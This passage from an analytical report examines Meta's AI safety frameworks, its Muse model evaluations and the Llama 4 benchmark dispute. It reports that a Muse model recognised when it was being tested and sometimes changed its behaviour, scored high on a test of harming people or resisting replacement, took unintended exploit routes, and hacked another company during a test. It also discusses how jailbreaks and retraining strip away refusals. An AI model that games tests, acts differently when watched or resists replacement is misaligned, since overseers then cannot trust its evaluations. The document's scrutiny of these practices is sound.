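Naming people makes it clearer whom to blame, but the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the unit that builds the Muse models. If a model is late and a test result is doubtful, the person who wants the launch supervises the person responsible for the risk assessment. Employees can report breaches confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation, but the reports go to the same two officials and the company's internal governance staff. The April framework gives the board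 general oversight of whether Meta's products comply with the company's rules and the law.

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promised the board more power. It would approve safety criteria and decide whether new models met them, according to Reporter.gr's Greek news report *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. Zuckerberg wrote that no one, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence develops, and he urged other companies to adopt similar arrangements. InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026) described the plan as independent oversight of release decisions.

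How independent the decision would be depends on which directors make it. Zuckerberg chairs the full board, so he would take part if the full board decided, but not if only independent directors voted. Even then, he controls the company and could replace directors who blocked a launch, though he would have to do so visibly. That is more of a check than the April framework provides.

Wang supported the general idea the following month. Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reported that he wanted outside evaluators and independent oversight of the safety criteria for launches. Meta and other large companies then signed a White House accord on AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the accord was voluntary and included internal controls, independent audits and board scrutiny, but that the government was considering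 making it legally binding.

According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company in the accord has since promised to have an in-house safety team and an outside auditor checking its models by the end of 2026. They would also aim for an independent committee of each board to meet by 31 January 2027.

That committee would review only whether Meta complies with the accord, while under the plan Zuckerberg described in August, the board would decide whether each model met Meta's safety criteria. Meta could set up the committee on time without giving any director a say in the next release.

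### A third framework, and rivals' views on halting

By October 2026 Meta was using another name for its rules. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says that the company trains, evaluates and releases its most capable models according to its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The announcement doesn't explain how this framework relates to the April one.

The model card suggests that much has stayed the same. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reported that it covers the same three kinds of risk. The ratings are also familiar. Meta could not rule out "high" for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards, and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" afterwards. But the conditions behind these labels may have changed, as those for "critical" did in April. Meta promised in the April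 framework to log and justify later changes, so a new version should come with an explanation of any rule it altered.

Meta's emphasis on safeguards is common among developers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One element they shared was a set of thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. The comparison predates Meta's April revision, so it is little help in judging which company would now be quickest to halt.

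The companies' leaders disagreed more openly in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk preferred to proceed more deliberately without stopping. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said it was up to each company to make its technology safe. He argued that companies already have commercial and legal reasons to do so, since people won't use agents that ignore their wishes. He cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model for several months while it worked on safety and security.

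The delay is some evidence that Meta will wait when it sees a problem. But customer demand offers little protection against the dangers in Meta's framework, because a person who wants help with a weapon also wants an agent that follows instructions. And if each company decides for itself, Meta would have to halt a critical model while its rivals kept working, which would hurt Meta most when it was already behind.

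## How Meta applied its frameworks to Llama 4 and the Muse models

Llama 4, released in April 2025, two months after the framework, was the framework's first big test, but Meta published very little about how it went. In the model card, the technical description that accompanies a download, Meta said it had used expert-designed tests to check whether Llama 4 could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks. It also described modelling the threat of cyberattacks, much as the framework requires, and concluded that there was no plausible risk of the model enabling a cyber catastrophe. Meta published no scores for these tests and did not rate the model's risk as "moderate", "high" or "critical".

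The conclusion may well have been right, since Llama 4 trailed the leading closed models. But outsiders couldn't check it or tell whether Meta had applied the framework in full. The framework covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced existing models. Meta advertised Llama 4 as competitive with those models, so it could hardly have argued that Llama 4 wasn't capable enough to be covered.

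### The first Muse Spark

Meta gave much more evidence for its next family of models, Muse. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages and covers the first Muse Spark, a closed model launched on 8 April 2026. The report is dated 28 April, but Meta's launch-day post already listed it among the company's safety work, so the later date may belong to a revised edition. If the 28 April version was the first full one, people used the model for 20 days before outsiders could examine Meta's reasons for releasing it.

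At launch, Meta said Muse Spark stayed within safe margins in every risk category, as Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026) reported. That was true only with safeguards, because Meta rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risk without them. Muse Spark scored 87.3% on questions about laboratory procedures, compared with 77.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 89.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, it scored 49.7%, almost the same as GPT-5.4.

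Meta also tested Muse Spark on "bottlenecks", the steps where an attacker would be most likely to fail, and compared the results with those of three unnamed open models.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out the operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

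The marginal-risk argument depends on roughly this comparison. In April, people could already download a model that did slightly better than Muse Spark on the biological bottlenecks, equally well on carrying out the operation, and worse on the chemical bottlenecks. Meta could have argued that its own model therefore added little danger, but it made the more cautious choice and rated the model "high".

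To bring the risk down to "moderate or lower", Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, added ways to detect and deter people who kept trying, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. With these safeguards, Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98.0% of the time on BioTIER, the set of weapons-related questions for which the April framework suggests a minimum of 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 95.4% of the time and GPT-5.4 75.4%.

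Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" for hacking. The model solved 65.4% of the puzzles in the CyBench test on the first attempt. With ten attempts, it would probably have passed the April framework's 75% threshold for moving on to harder tests. In Meta's harder tests, it completed none of the ten simulated attacks, which required many steps.

Irregular, an outside security testing company, found much the same. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved four of the company's six hardest self-contained challenges at least once. The model could survey a target competently and sometimes break in, but it could not reliably combine these steps into a complete attack.

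Meta's rating for loss of control, also "moderate or lower", is easier to doubt. There are good reasons to think the model could not have escaped control, since it was poor at machine-learning research and struggled to pursue a hidden goal without its main work suffering. But its inclinations were less reassuring. Meta recorded a score of 47.7% (lower is better) on Agentic Misalignment, a test that tempts a model to do harm in pursuit of a goal or to avoid being replaced. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%.

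The April framework's suggested limit on this test is 50%, so Muse Spark passed by 2.3 percentage points. Meta announced the framework on the day it launched the model, so it must have been working on both at once, and the limit may reflect what Muse Spark could achieve rather than what would be safe. The limit is only illustrative, but this is the clearest case in which a stricter one would have caused problems for Meta.

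Meta also disclosed weaknesses outside the framework's ratings. Attackers who adapted their approach over several messages got the model to break its content rules in 44.6% of cases, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Meta gave the model tools and asked it to carry out harmful tasks, it complied 26.0% of the time, more than three times as often as Claude. Meta treated the results from tests with tools as a baseline for future products, because its assistant did not yet let people connect the tools that most of these attacks needed.

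A few of these findings also covered Contemplating, a slower mode in which several copies of the model reason in parallel. Meta was already introducing it gradually at launch. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* says the company repeated only the tests most relevant to stronger reasoning and carried over the safeguards from the ordinary model. Meta again could not rule out "high" chemical and biological risk beforehand and settled on "moderate or lower" afterwards.

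### A model that recognised its tests

All these results depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in normal use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had reason to doubt this because Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen in any model, meaning it often recognised that it was being tested. In some scenarios, Muse Spark identified an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated.

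Meta investigated and found evidence that awareness of being tested had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Most of the affected tests came from outside Meta and used published material, which the model might have seen in training. On Meta's own tests of dangerous capabilities, the model hardly ever mentioned being tested, and Meta did not find enough evidence to conclude that it was deliberately doing badly.

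This supports the ratings on weapons and hacking fairly well, because they depend mostly on what the model can do. It supports the rating on loss of control less well, because that also depends on what the model is inclined to do. Meta found some awareness of being tested on its alignment tests too. It could count only the cases where the model mentioned this awareness, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the entire evaluation look credible, and that observing the model's behaviour would not be enough to rule this out.

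The same doubt applies to Muse Spark's good result on PropensityBench, which puts models under pressure, such as a shortage of resources, in 5,874 scenarios and records whether they choose a dangerous tool. Muse Spark chose such tools less often than other leading models, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. A model that recognises the test could look safer than it is. But Muse Spark did badly on Agentic Misalignment despite its awareness of being tested, so that awareness evidently did not always make it behave well.

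### Muse Spark 1.1 and hacking

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) kept the "high" rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and added that the company could no longer rule out "high" for cybersecurity. The new version had improved a great deal at hacking puzzles but was still far behind GPT-5.5 at realistic attacks.

| Hacking test, share solved at the first attempt | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
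|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench (puzzles) | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| CyberGym (flaws in real software) | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks with many steps) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 26.0% |

If Meta had judged its model only against the leading models, it could have dismissed the risk. Instead, it considered a "high" rating for a model that completed 0.5% of the realistic attacks. This suggests that the April framework influenced its assessment and that Meta was not using its trailing position as an excuse.

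Meta was also opening the model to outside developers for the first time, through an interface that let them connect it to their own tools. Meta let a small group of outsiders try the model first. It then used the same kinds of safeguards as before, adapted to the new interface: it trained the model to refuse, deterred people who persisted, and examined patterns of use over time. Meta also advised developers to add their own controls, such as limiting the model's tools and isolating the computer it worked on. With the safeguards in place, Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower" in all three areas.

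The model itself had become much safer in the tests. Its score on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. In one set of tests, attempts to make it help with hacking succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5 and 42.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. It also refused 5.7% of harmless security requests, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.5. Refusals of this kind had made closed models useless to Hugging Face during the July break-in.

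Meta's figures show a large improvement in resistance to attacks on the content rules, but its size depends on which report's figure is used for the first Muse Spark. In July, Meta said that such attacks had succeeded 25.2% of the time against that model and 0.5% against its successor. In April, it had reported 44.6% for the first model on a test of the same name. Meta had presumably changed the test or the attacks, so only the two July figures are comparable.

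### How Meta could rate an open version as safe

Muse Spark Open is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had released in closed form in August, according to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), an announcement by Meta's PyTorch team. Meta does not appear to have published a separate rating for 1.2, so the nearest guide is the July report on 1.1. Version 1.2 was newer and Meta had trained it for coding, so its hacking ability before safeguards was probably too great to rule out a "high" rating.

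Meta launched the closed Muse Wonder Full three days before Muse Spark Open. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »* reported that Meta lowered the closed model's chemical and biological risk with extra safety training and system-level classifiers, programs that check requests or answers for dangerous content.

| Release | "High" risk found, or not ruled out, before safeguards | Main safeguards | Meta's conclusion |
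|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (closed, April) | Chemical and biological | Refusals, deterrence of persistent misuse, long-term monitoring | "Moderate or lower" |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (closed, July) | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity | The same, adapted for outside developers | "Moderate or lower" |
| Muse Wonder Full (closed, October) | Chemical and biological | Safety training, system-level classifiers | "Moderate or lower" |
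| Muse Spark Open (open, October) | No rating in the launch announcement | Additional safety training | Met the framework's thresholds for release |

Meta relied partly on system-level safeguards for each closed model, but it could not rely on them for Muse Spark Open. PyTorch says Meta gave the model additional safety training to make it more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta says the model card results show strong safeguards across the risks it measured, and that the model met the thresholds its framework requires for release.

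One possible explanation is that the system-level safeguards had never contributed much. Meta's April results give this some support. Attempts to make the first Muse Spark help with hacking succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model alone and 8.2% against Meta's assistant, which had the extra protections. The July report lists a BioTIER score of 97.7% under the plain name "Muse Spark 1.1", which it defines as the model without system-level guardrails. So the model seems to have refused nearly all dangerous biology questions without those guardrails.

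But a test of this kind cannot measure the value of watching an account over time. Suppose the model gives unsafe answers to 2.3% of dangerous questions, at random. A person whom the host bans after five attempts has an 11% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Someone with a private copy, where nobody counts the attempts, can try a hundred times, which raises the chance to 90% even though the model refuses just as reliably. In reality, the failures may be concentrated on milder questions, which would make the result less worrying.

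The larger problem is retraining, which Meta promised in the April framework to consider when assessing open models. By July it had part of what it needed, a version of Muse Spark 1.1 built without refusal training to measure the model's full abilities. That version resembles what an attacker gets by removing the refusals, but not what a skilled group could get by also adding new knowledge.

The safeguard Meta describes is of the type researchers have found easiest to remove. Meta added it in post-training, after the model had acquired most of its knowledge. Filtering the original training data might have given longer-lasting protection, at least for biology. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, which suggests that Meta did not build a separate, filtered base model for the open release. Meta might have filtered the data for both, but its announcement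 mentions only the extra post-training.

Meta may instead have concluded that a retrained copy would still add little to what people could do with other open models. Its bottleneck tests in April suggest this for biology, and stronger open models had become available by October. This would be a respectable argument, but it is different from arguing that the safeguards are strong. If Meta based its decision on this argument, it should publish the comparison, with refusals removed from both Muse Spark Open and its rivals.

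A fourth possibility is that the new rules are easier to meet. Meta released Muse Spark Open under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and its ratings for Muse Wonder Full are slightly odd. In July, Meta could not rule out "high" cyber risk for Muse Spark 1.1. Muse Wonder Full is a stronger model, but Help Net Security's October article on it mentioned that finding only for chemical and biological misuse. The article may have left out the cyber rating before safeguards. If it did not, Meta ought to explain why a more capable model poses less cyber risk.

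### Publishing the weights before the report

The April framework requires Meta to update the preparedness report promptly when a closed model becomes open. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open with a model card containing detailed results, and said that a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Anyone could therefore download the model before Meta had published its complete reasoning.

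Whether this broke a promise depends on how one reads the rules. "Promptly" allows some delay, and Meta had moved to the newer framework by then. But timing matters more for opening the weights than for any other change that can call for an update, since Meta can't recall the copies if outsiders find a serious error in the report.

Meta says it completed its evaluation before the release, and the late report doesn't show that the testing was late. Publishing the report first would have required only a short wait, but Meta had a competitive reason not to wait, since Reflection or Mistral might have published first. Releasing the report late fits the definition of cutting corners on honest reporting better than anything else in the Muse releases, though it is a fairly mild case.

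Meta had also hosted version 1.2, the basis for Muse Spark Open, only since August, so that version had been under observation for less time than the model family as a whole. That was long enough to reveal common faults but not necessarily rare ones.

Independent testers can now fill part of the gap. Apollo, Irregular and the Maryland team studied the first Muse Spark, which was closed, so their results are of little use in judging how well the open version resists tampering. A university group with the weights could retrain the model without Meta's permission and measure how many training steps it takes to remove the refusals. The result would be more informative than another score for the unmodified model.

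Muse Glimmer is a small open model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark. A distilled model is normally weaker than the original. If Glimmer is weaker in every dangerous area, the April framework may not count it as frontier AI, and Meta would not have to produce a preparedness report. But the framework also covers any model at least as advanced as one that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, and Meta judged the first Muse Spark dangerous in this way for chemical and biological risk. Meta would therefore need to know how much of Spark's chemical and biological knowledge Glimmer retained.

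### The August hacking incident and the delayed launch

In early August 2026, days before Meta released Muse Glimmer, news emerged that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test. This was the kind of event the framework was supposed to help prevent. Meta's ratings of "moderate or lower" described the models as customers used them, with safeguards on, so they did not guarantee how a model would behave in testing, when developers often switch safeguards off to find out what it can do.

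The April framework covers risks inside the company. Meta promised to assess them regularly and to give the authorities a summary where appropriate. It also promised to update a model's public preparedness report promptly after a major incident. A break-in at another company seems to qualify, so outsiders can use the incident as a simple check on whether Meta keeps that promise.

The incident is evidence that Meta was careless in running tests, but only weak evidence that it was less careful than its rivals, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. It does not directly concern open weights. It is relevant to Muse Spark Open mainly because it shows that Meta's hacking tests may underestimate what a model will do when it can attack real computers rather than simulated ones.

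A later result supports that concern. On ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. Muse Wonder Full obtained 92 of these texts, but Meta's own check found that it had used the intended flaw in only 21 cases and found another way in for the other 71, according to Clubic. The score is therefore a poor measure of the skill the test was built for. The result also shows that the model readily finds routes its testers had not planned for, which is roughly how a test can end up reaching another company's computers.

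The best evidence that Meta will sometimes put safety ahead of speed is Zuckerberg's statement in September that it had held back a Muse launch for several months to work on safety and security. He thinks even two months' advantage matters a great deal, so a delay of that length would have been a real sacrifice for a company trying to catch up.

Only Meta can confirm this evidence. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while arguing that companies did not need a coordinated slowdown, so he had a reason to present it favourably. The claim would be much stronger if Meta published an account of the problem, the rating it received and the test that showed it was fixed. Clubic reports that Meta launched its Muse agent on 8 September despite flaws found in testing. This report and Zuckerberg's account could both be true, because a company can spend months fixing the worst problems and then accept the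 rest. The framework allows this if the remaining risks are "moderate or lower" and Meta eventually explains why it judged them so.

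## The Llama 4 benchmark dispute

The main charge against Meta over Llama 4 was that it had misreported the model's performance, rather than its safety. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score from a version nobody could download, which it has admitted. Critics also accused Meta of picking the best of many secret versions, which is plausible but unproven. They further accused it of training the model on test questions, which Meta denies and nobody has proved.

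### What happened in April 2025

On Saturday 5 April, Meta released two free models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" for Maverick and, in the same sentence, gave a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), the score put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

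Within two days, researchers noticed in the small print of Meta's documentation that the version on LMArena was "optimized for conversationality" and was not the one Meta had released. Meta had therefore combined the released model's price with the other version's score.

On 7 April LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear it had customized the model to please voters. In the fuller statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena also promised to publish more than 2,000 of the model's contests, add the downloadable Maverick to its site and tighten its rules.

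The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that by 12 April the downloadable version had its own rank, 32nd. That rank understates the quality of a decent model that Meta had advertised as nearly the best. Many scores on the leaderboard were close together, and Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below an older Chinese model, Qwen 2.5. On Artificial Analysis's general index, the released Maverick scored 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind DeepSeek's V3 at 53. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time.

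### How votes become ratings

A visitor to LMArena types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. LMArena scores the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from paired contests and accounts for the strength of each opponent. It gives each model a strength π, and the chance that model A beats model B is π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)). If A is three times as strong as B, it should win 75% of the time. LMArena computes the strengths that best fit all the votes.

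LMArena converts the strengths to a scale like the one used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of contests, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%. Two models that have never competed directly can still be compared if they have faced the same opponents.

The ratings measure voters' preferences, which depend only partly on accuracy. Suppose two equally good models each win half their contests, and voters decide 30% of the contests by style because they can't tell which answer is better. If one developer tunes its model's style until the model wins 80% of those contests, its overall share of wins rises from 50% to 59%. That is equivalent to about 63 rating points, even though its answers are no more accurate.

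The contests LMArena published suggest that Meta's experimental version gained in this way. According to The Decoder, that version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. LMArena offers an optional correction, called style control, meant to remove the effects of length and formatting. The experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth when style control was on. Fifth is still far above 32nd, so either the version had other real strengths or the correction didn't cover some of what voters liked, such as a friendly tone.

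Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, complained that the tuned arena version's "juvenile" character was damaging the release's reputation, though he called the model available from hosting companies "quite smart", according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*.

### The special version

Nobody disputes that Meta submitted a special version. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". She did not explain why Meta had used that version's score to advertise a different model.

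Zuckerberg was franker a few weeks later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In the passage Willison quotes, he said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version ranked lower because it lacked that tuning. He was arguing that people shouldn't put too much trust in such benchmarks. The advice is reasonable, but Meta had featured the score among the main points of its announcement.

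In its defence, Meta labelled the version "experimental" from the first day and broke no explicit rule, but the label gave readers too little information. A developer choosing a model would probably have taken it to mean an early version of Maverick, rather than one Meta had tuned for voters and did not intend to release. Even Simon Willison, who follows new models closely, told The Verge that the second-place ranking had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print.

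LMArena shares some of the blame. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena says its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick was not publicly available, yet LMArena listed it in second place. Either LMArena believed Meta was about to release the model, or it did not check.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, saying the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports him saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He added that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved, a few months before Meta rebuilt its AI work under Wang.

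LeCun held a senior post at Meta, so his account carries weight, but he was leaving to start his own company and had fallen out with Meta's management. He spoke of benchmarks in the plural, which suggests the practice went beyond LMArena. However, *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* reports that Artificial Analysis confirmed Meta's published scores on the benchmarks Meta had chosen, which is some evidence against a very broad reading. If Meta had used special versions for those tests too, an outsider running the released model should have got noticeably lower scores.

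### The best of 27

At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused LMArena of letting a few large developers test many unreleased models at once and publish only the score they liked. They analyzed about 2 million contests among 243 models from 42 developers. To find the unreleased models, they collected some 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google. They also found 16 Meta versions on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images, bringing the company's total to 43.

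The count is approximate, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The period also fell just before the Llama 4 launch, when Meta had more reason than usual to test. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had submitted its own models.

Even if the count is exactly right, it shows only that Meta could have picked its highest-scoring version, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the private versions' scores. Still, a company choosing a score to advertise would have little reason to pick a low one.

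Picking the highest-scoring version of a model inflates its score even when all the versions are equally good. A measured rating reflects both the model's true strength and luck in which voters turn up and what they ask. If 27 versions have the same true rating, and measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer will appear about 20 points better than it is, because the highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the middle. The excess is about 6 points with 2 versions, 15 with 10, and 22 with 50, so most of the gain comes from the first few extra tries.

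An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small Cohere model to the arena twice, under different names, and got ratings of 1052 and 1069. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 if they are the usual 95% margins. Four other models ranked between the two copies.

LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes only its best result exploits such noise.

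If the versions really differ, the observed scores reflect both the true differences and the measurement error. Suppose the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the error is still 10. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the best of 27 versions should score 45 points above the average version. On average, 20²/(20² + 10²), or four-fifths, of that lead is real.

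| Standard deviation of true ratings | Best observed score, above the average version | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 points | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 points | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 points | 36 | 9 |
| 30 points | 63 points | 57 | 6 |

The more the versions differ, the more a developer gains from testing many of them, and the smaller the share of that gain that is due to luck. This supports part of LMArena's reply, that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model and that helping developers find their best one is useful. But "better" here means better at winning votes, and users benefit only if the developer releases the winning model. Meta released a different model, so users did not get the improvement that the score reflected.

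The two sides also argued about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the first figure requires a spread (standard deviation) of about 65 points and the second only about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and the objection seems fair.

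LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to what luck alone would produce. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of a rating is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally strong versions would be rated about 14 points too high. LMArena's figure is therefore believable for equally strong versions, but it doesn't cover the larger gains from versions that differ in strength.

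LMArena adds that the luck fades as new people vote. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 2,000 should cut the excess to about 7. When a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes. This would help people who consult the leaderboard later, but it would not have helped those who read Meta's announcement on launch day.

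Luck probably explains little of Maverick's fall from second to 32nd. In the part of the leaderboard where the identical Cohere models ranked, 20 points made a difference of about five places, though other parts may be more or less crowded. Most of the 30-place drop must have come from real differences between the two versions of Maverick, chiefly the tuning.

LMArena also denied favouring anyone. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. Even a policy open to every developer favours companies with dozens of versions to test. Singh and colleagues found no private models from universities and suspected that only some developers knew about private testing.

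### Training on the test

The most serious accusation, which has the least evidence to support it, came from an anonymous writer on a Chinese-language forum who claimed to work on Llama at Meta. The writer said that managers had suggested mixing questions from various benchmarks into the last stage of training. A model trained on a test's questions can score well by remembering the answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it will handle new questions.

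In the unverified post, the writer also claimed to have resigned and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the Llama 4 technical report, according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. They said they had heard that a Meta vice president of AI had resigned for the same reason. They probably meant Joelle Pineau, who had announced her departure the week before. But VentureBeat points out that Pineau worked in a separate research group, thanked her managers warmly and promoted Llama 4 that weekend.

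Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, replied that the claim was "simply not true" and that Meta "would never do that". He blamed users' mixed results on hosting companies that had not yet set the models up properly.

Some evidence suggests that technical details mattered. Artificial Analysis had been marking multiple-choice answers wrong when the models phrased them as "The best answer is A". After it began accepting that wording, Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50.

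Other poor results are harder to blame on the setup. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens of text at once. On a test of understanding long stories run by the website Fiction.live, Scout got 15.6% right at 120,000 tokens, Maverick 28.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. One user reported that Maverick solved only 16% of a set of 225 coding tasks. One would expect results like these if Meta had trained on the tests whose scores it published, but also if it had published scores only from tests its models did well on, which is common and much less serious.

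Artificial Analysis confirmed Meta's scores, but that doesn't settle the question either, because a model that had memorized the answers would do just as well when an independent tester used the same questions. Anyone with the weights can still run a better check by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and seeing whether the score drops.

Training on questions collected from the arena falls between honest training and cheating. Developers receive real visitors' questions through each private version they test there, and some of those questions are asked again. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions they received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. They then trained three versions of a small model with different shares of arena data. On a set of difficult arena questions, the version trained without arena data beat a small Llama 3.1 model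 23.5% of the time, while the version trained with 70% arena data won 49.9% of the time. The model's score on a general knowledge test did not improve.

LMArena objected that this experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of live voters. The result still suggests that a developer can make a model much better at arena questions without making it better at much else. Nobody has shown that Meta trained on arena data.

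### Whether outsiders could check safety claims

Meta's conduct counts as cutting corners on honest reporting, but it doesn't show that Meta skimped on safety tests. A company willing to make its model look better than it is in one kind of test might do so in another, but the incentive is different, because few customers choose a model for its biology safety score, whereas second place on LMArena was news throughout the AI world.

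Open release helped expose the problem. LMArena could test the same files that people were downloading, and Meta could not quietly replace them with the tuned version, as a closed developer could have done. But access to the weights was not essential. Researchers first caught the discrepancy by reading Meta's small print, and outsiders can also test a closed model through its interface.

The same kind of check on safety requires published results to compare with, and there were few for Llama 4 because Meta reported no scores for dangerous abilities. The announcement's section on safeguards describes Meta's methods, but its only results concern political balance. Meta says, for example, that Llama 4 refuses less than 2% of debated political and social questions, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. An outsider who had the list of questions could test that claim.

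Claims about what a model refuses are the easiest safety claims to check, since anyone can send it dangerous requests and count how many it answers. Claims about what a model can do are harder to check, because testers often keep questions about weapons secret for good reason, and an uplift study needs volunteers, laboratory space and money. Outsiders can refute a developer's claim that its model can't do something by getting the model to do it, but if they fail, they may just not have tried hard enough. They also can't tell from testing a model whether its developer ran its own tests before or after the release.

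Testing many versions of a model and reporting the best score can also make the model look safer than it is. For one of its loss-of-control tests, Meta later suggested that a model should behave badly no more than 50% of the time. If 27 versions all had a true rate of 52%, and the measurement error were 2 points, the best would score about 48% and appear to pass. There is no evidence that Meta has done this with a safety test. A developer could rule it out by saying how many versions it tested, retesting the chosen one from scratch, and publishing a digital fingerprint of the tested files so that anyone could confirm they match the download.

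## The turn to superintelligence, and whether the open bet worked

After two years of giving Llama away, Meta had a large following among developers, but its flagship model, Llama 4, disappointed them. Zuckerberg responded by hiring a new AI team at enormous cost. Under that team, Meta has kept its best models closed and nearly caught up with the leading AI companies.

### Rebuilding after Llama 4

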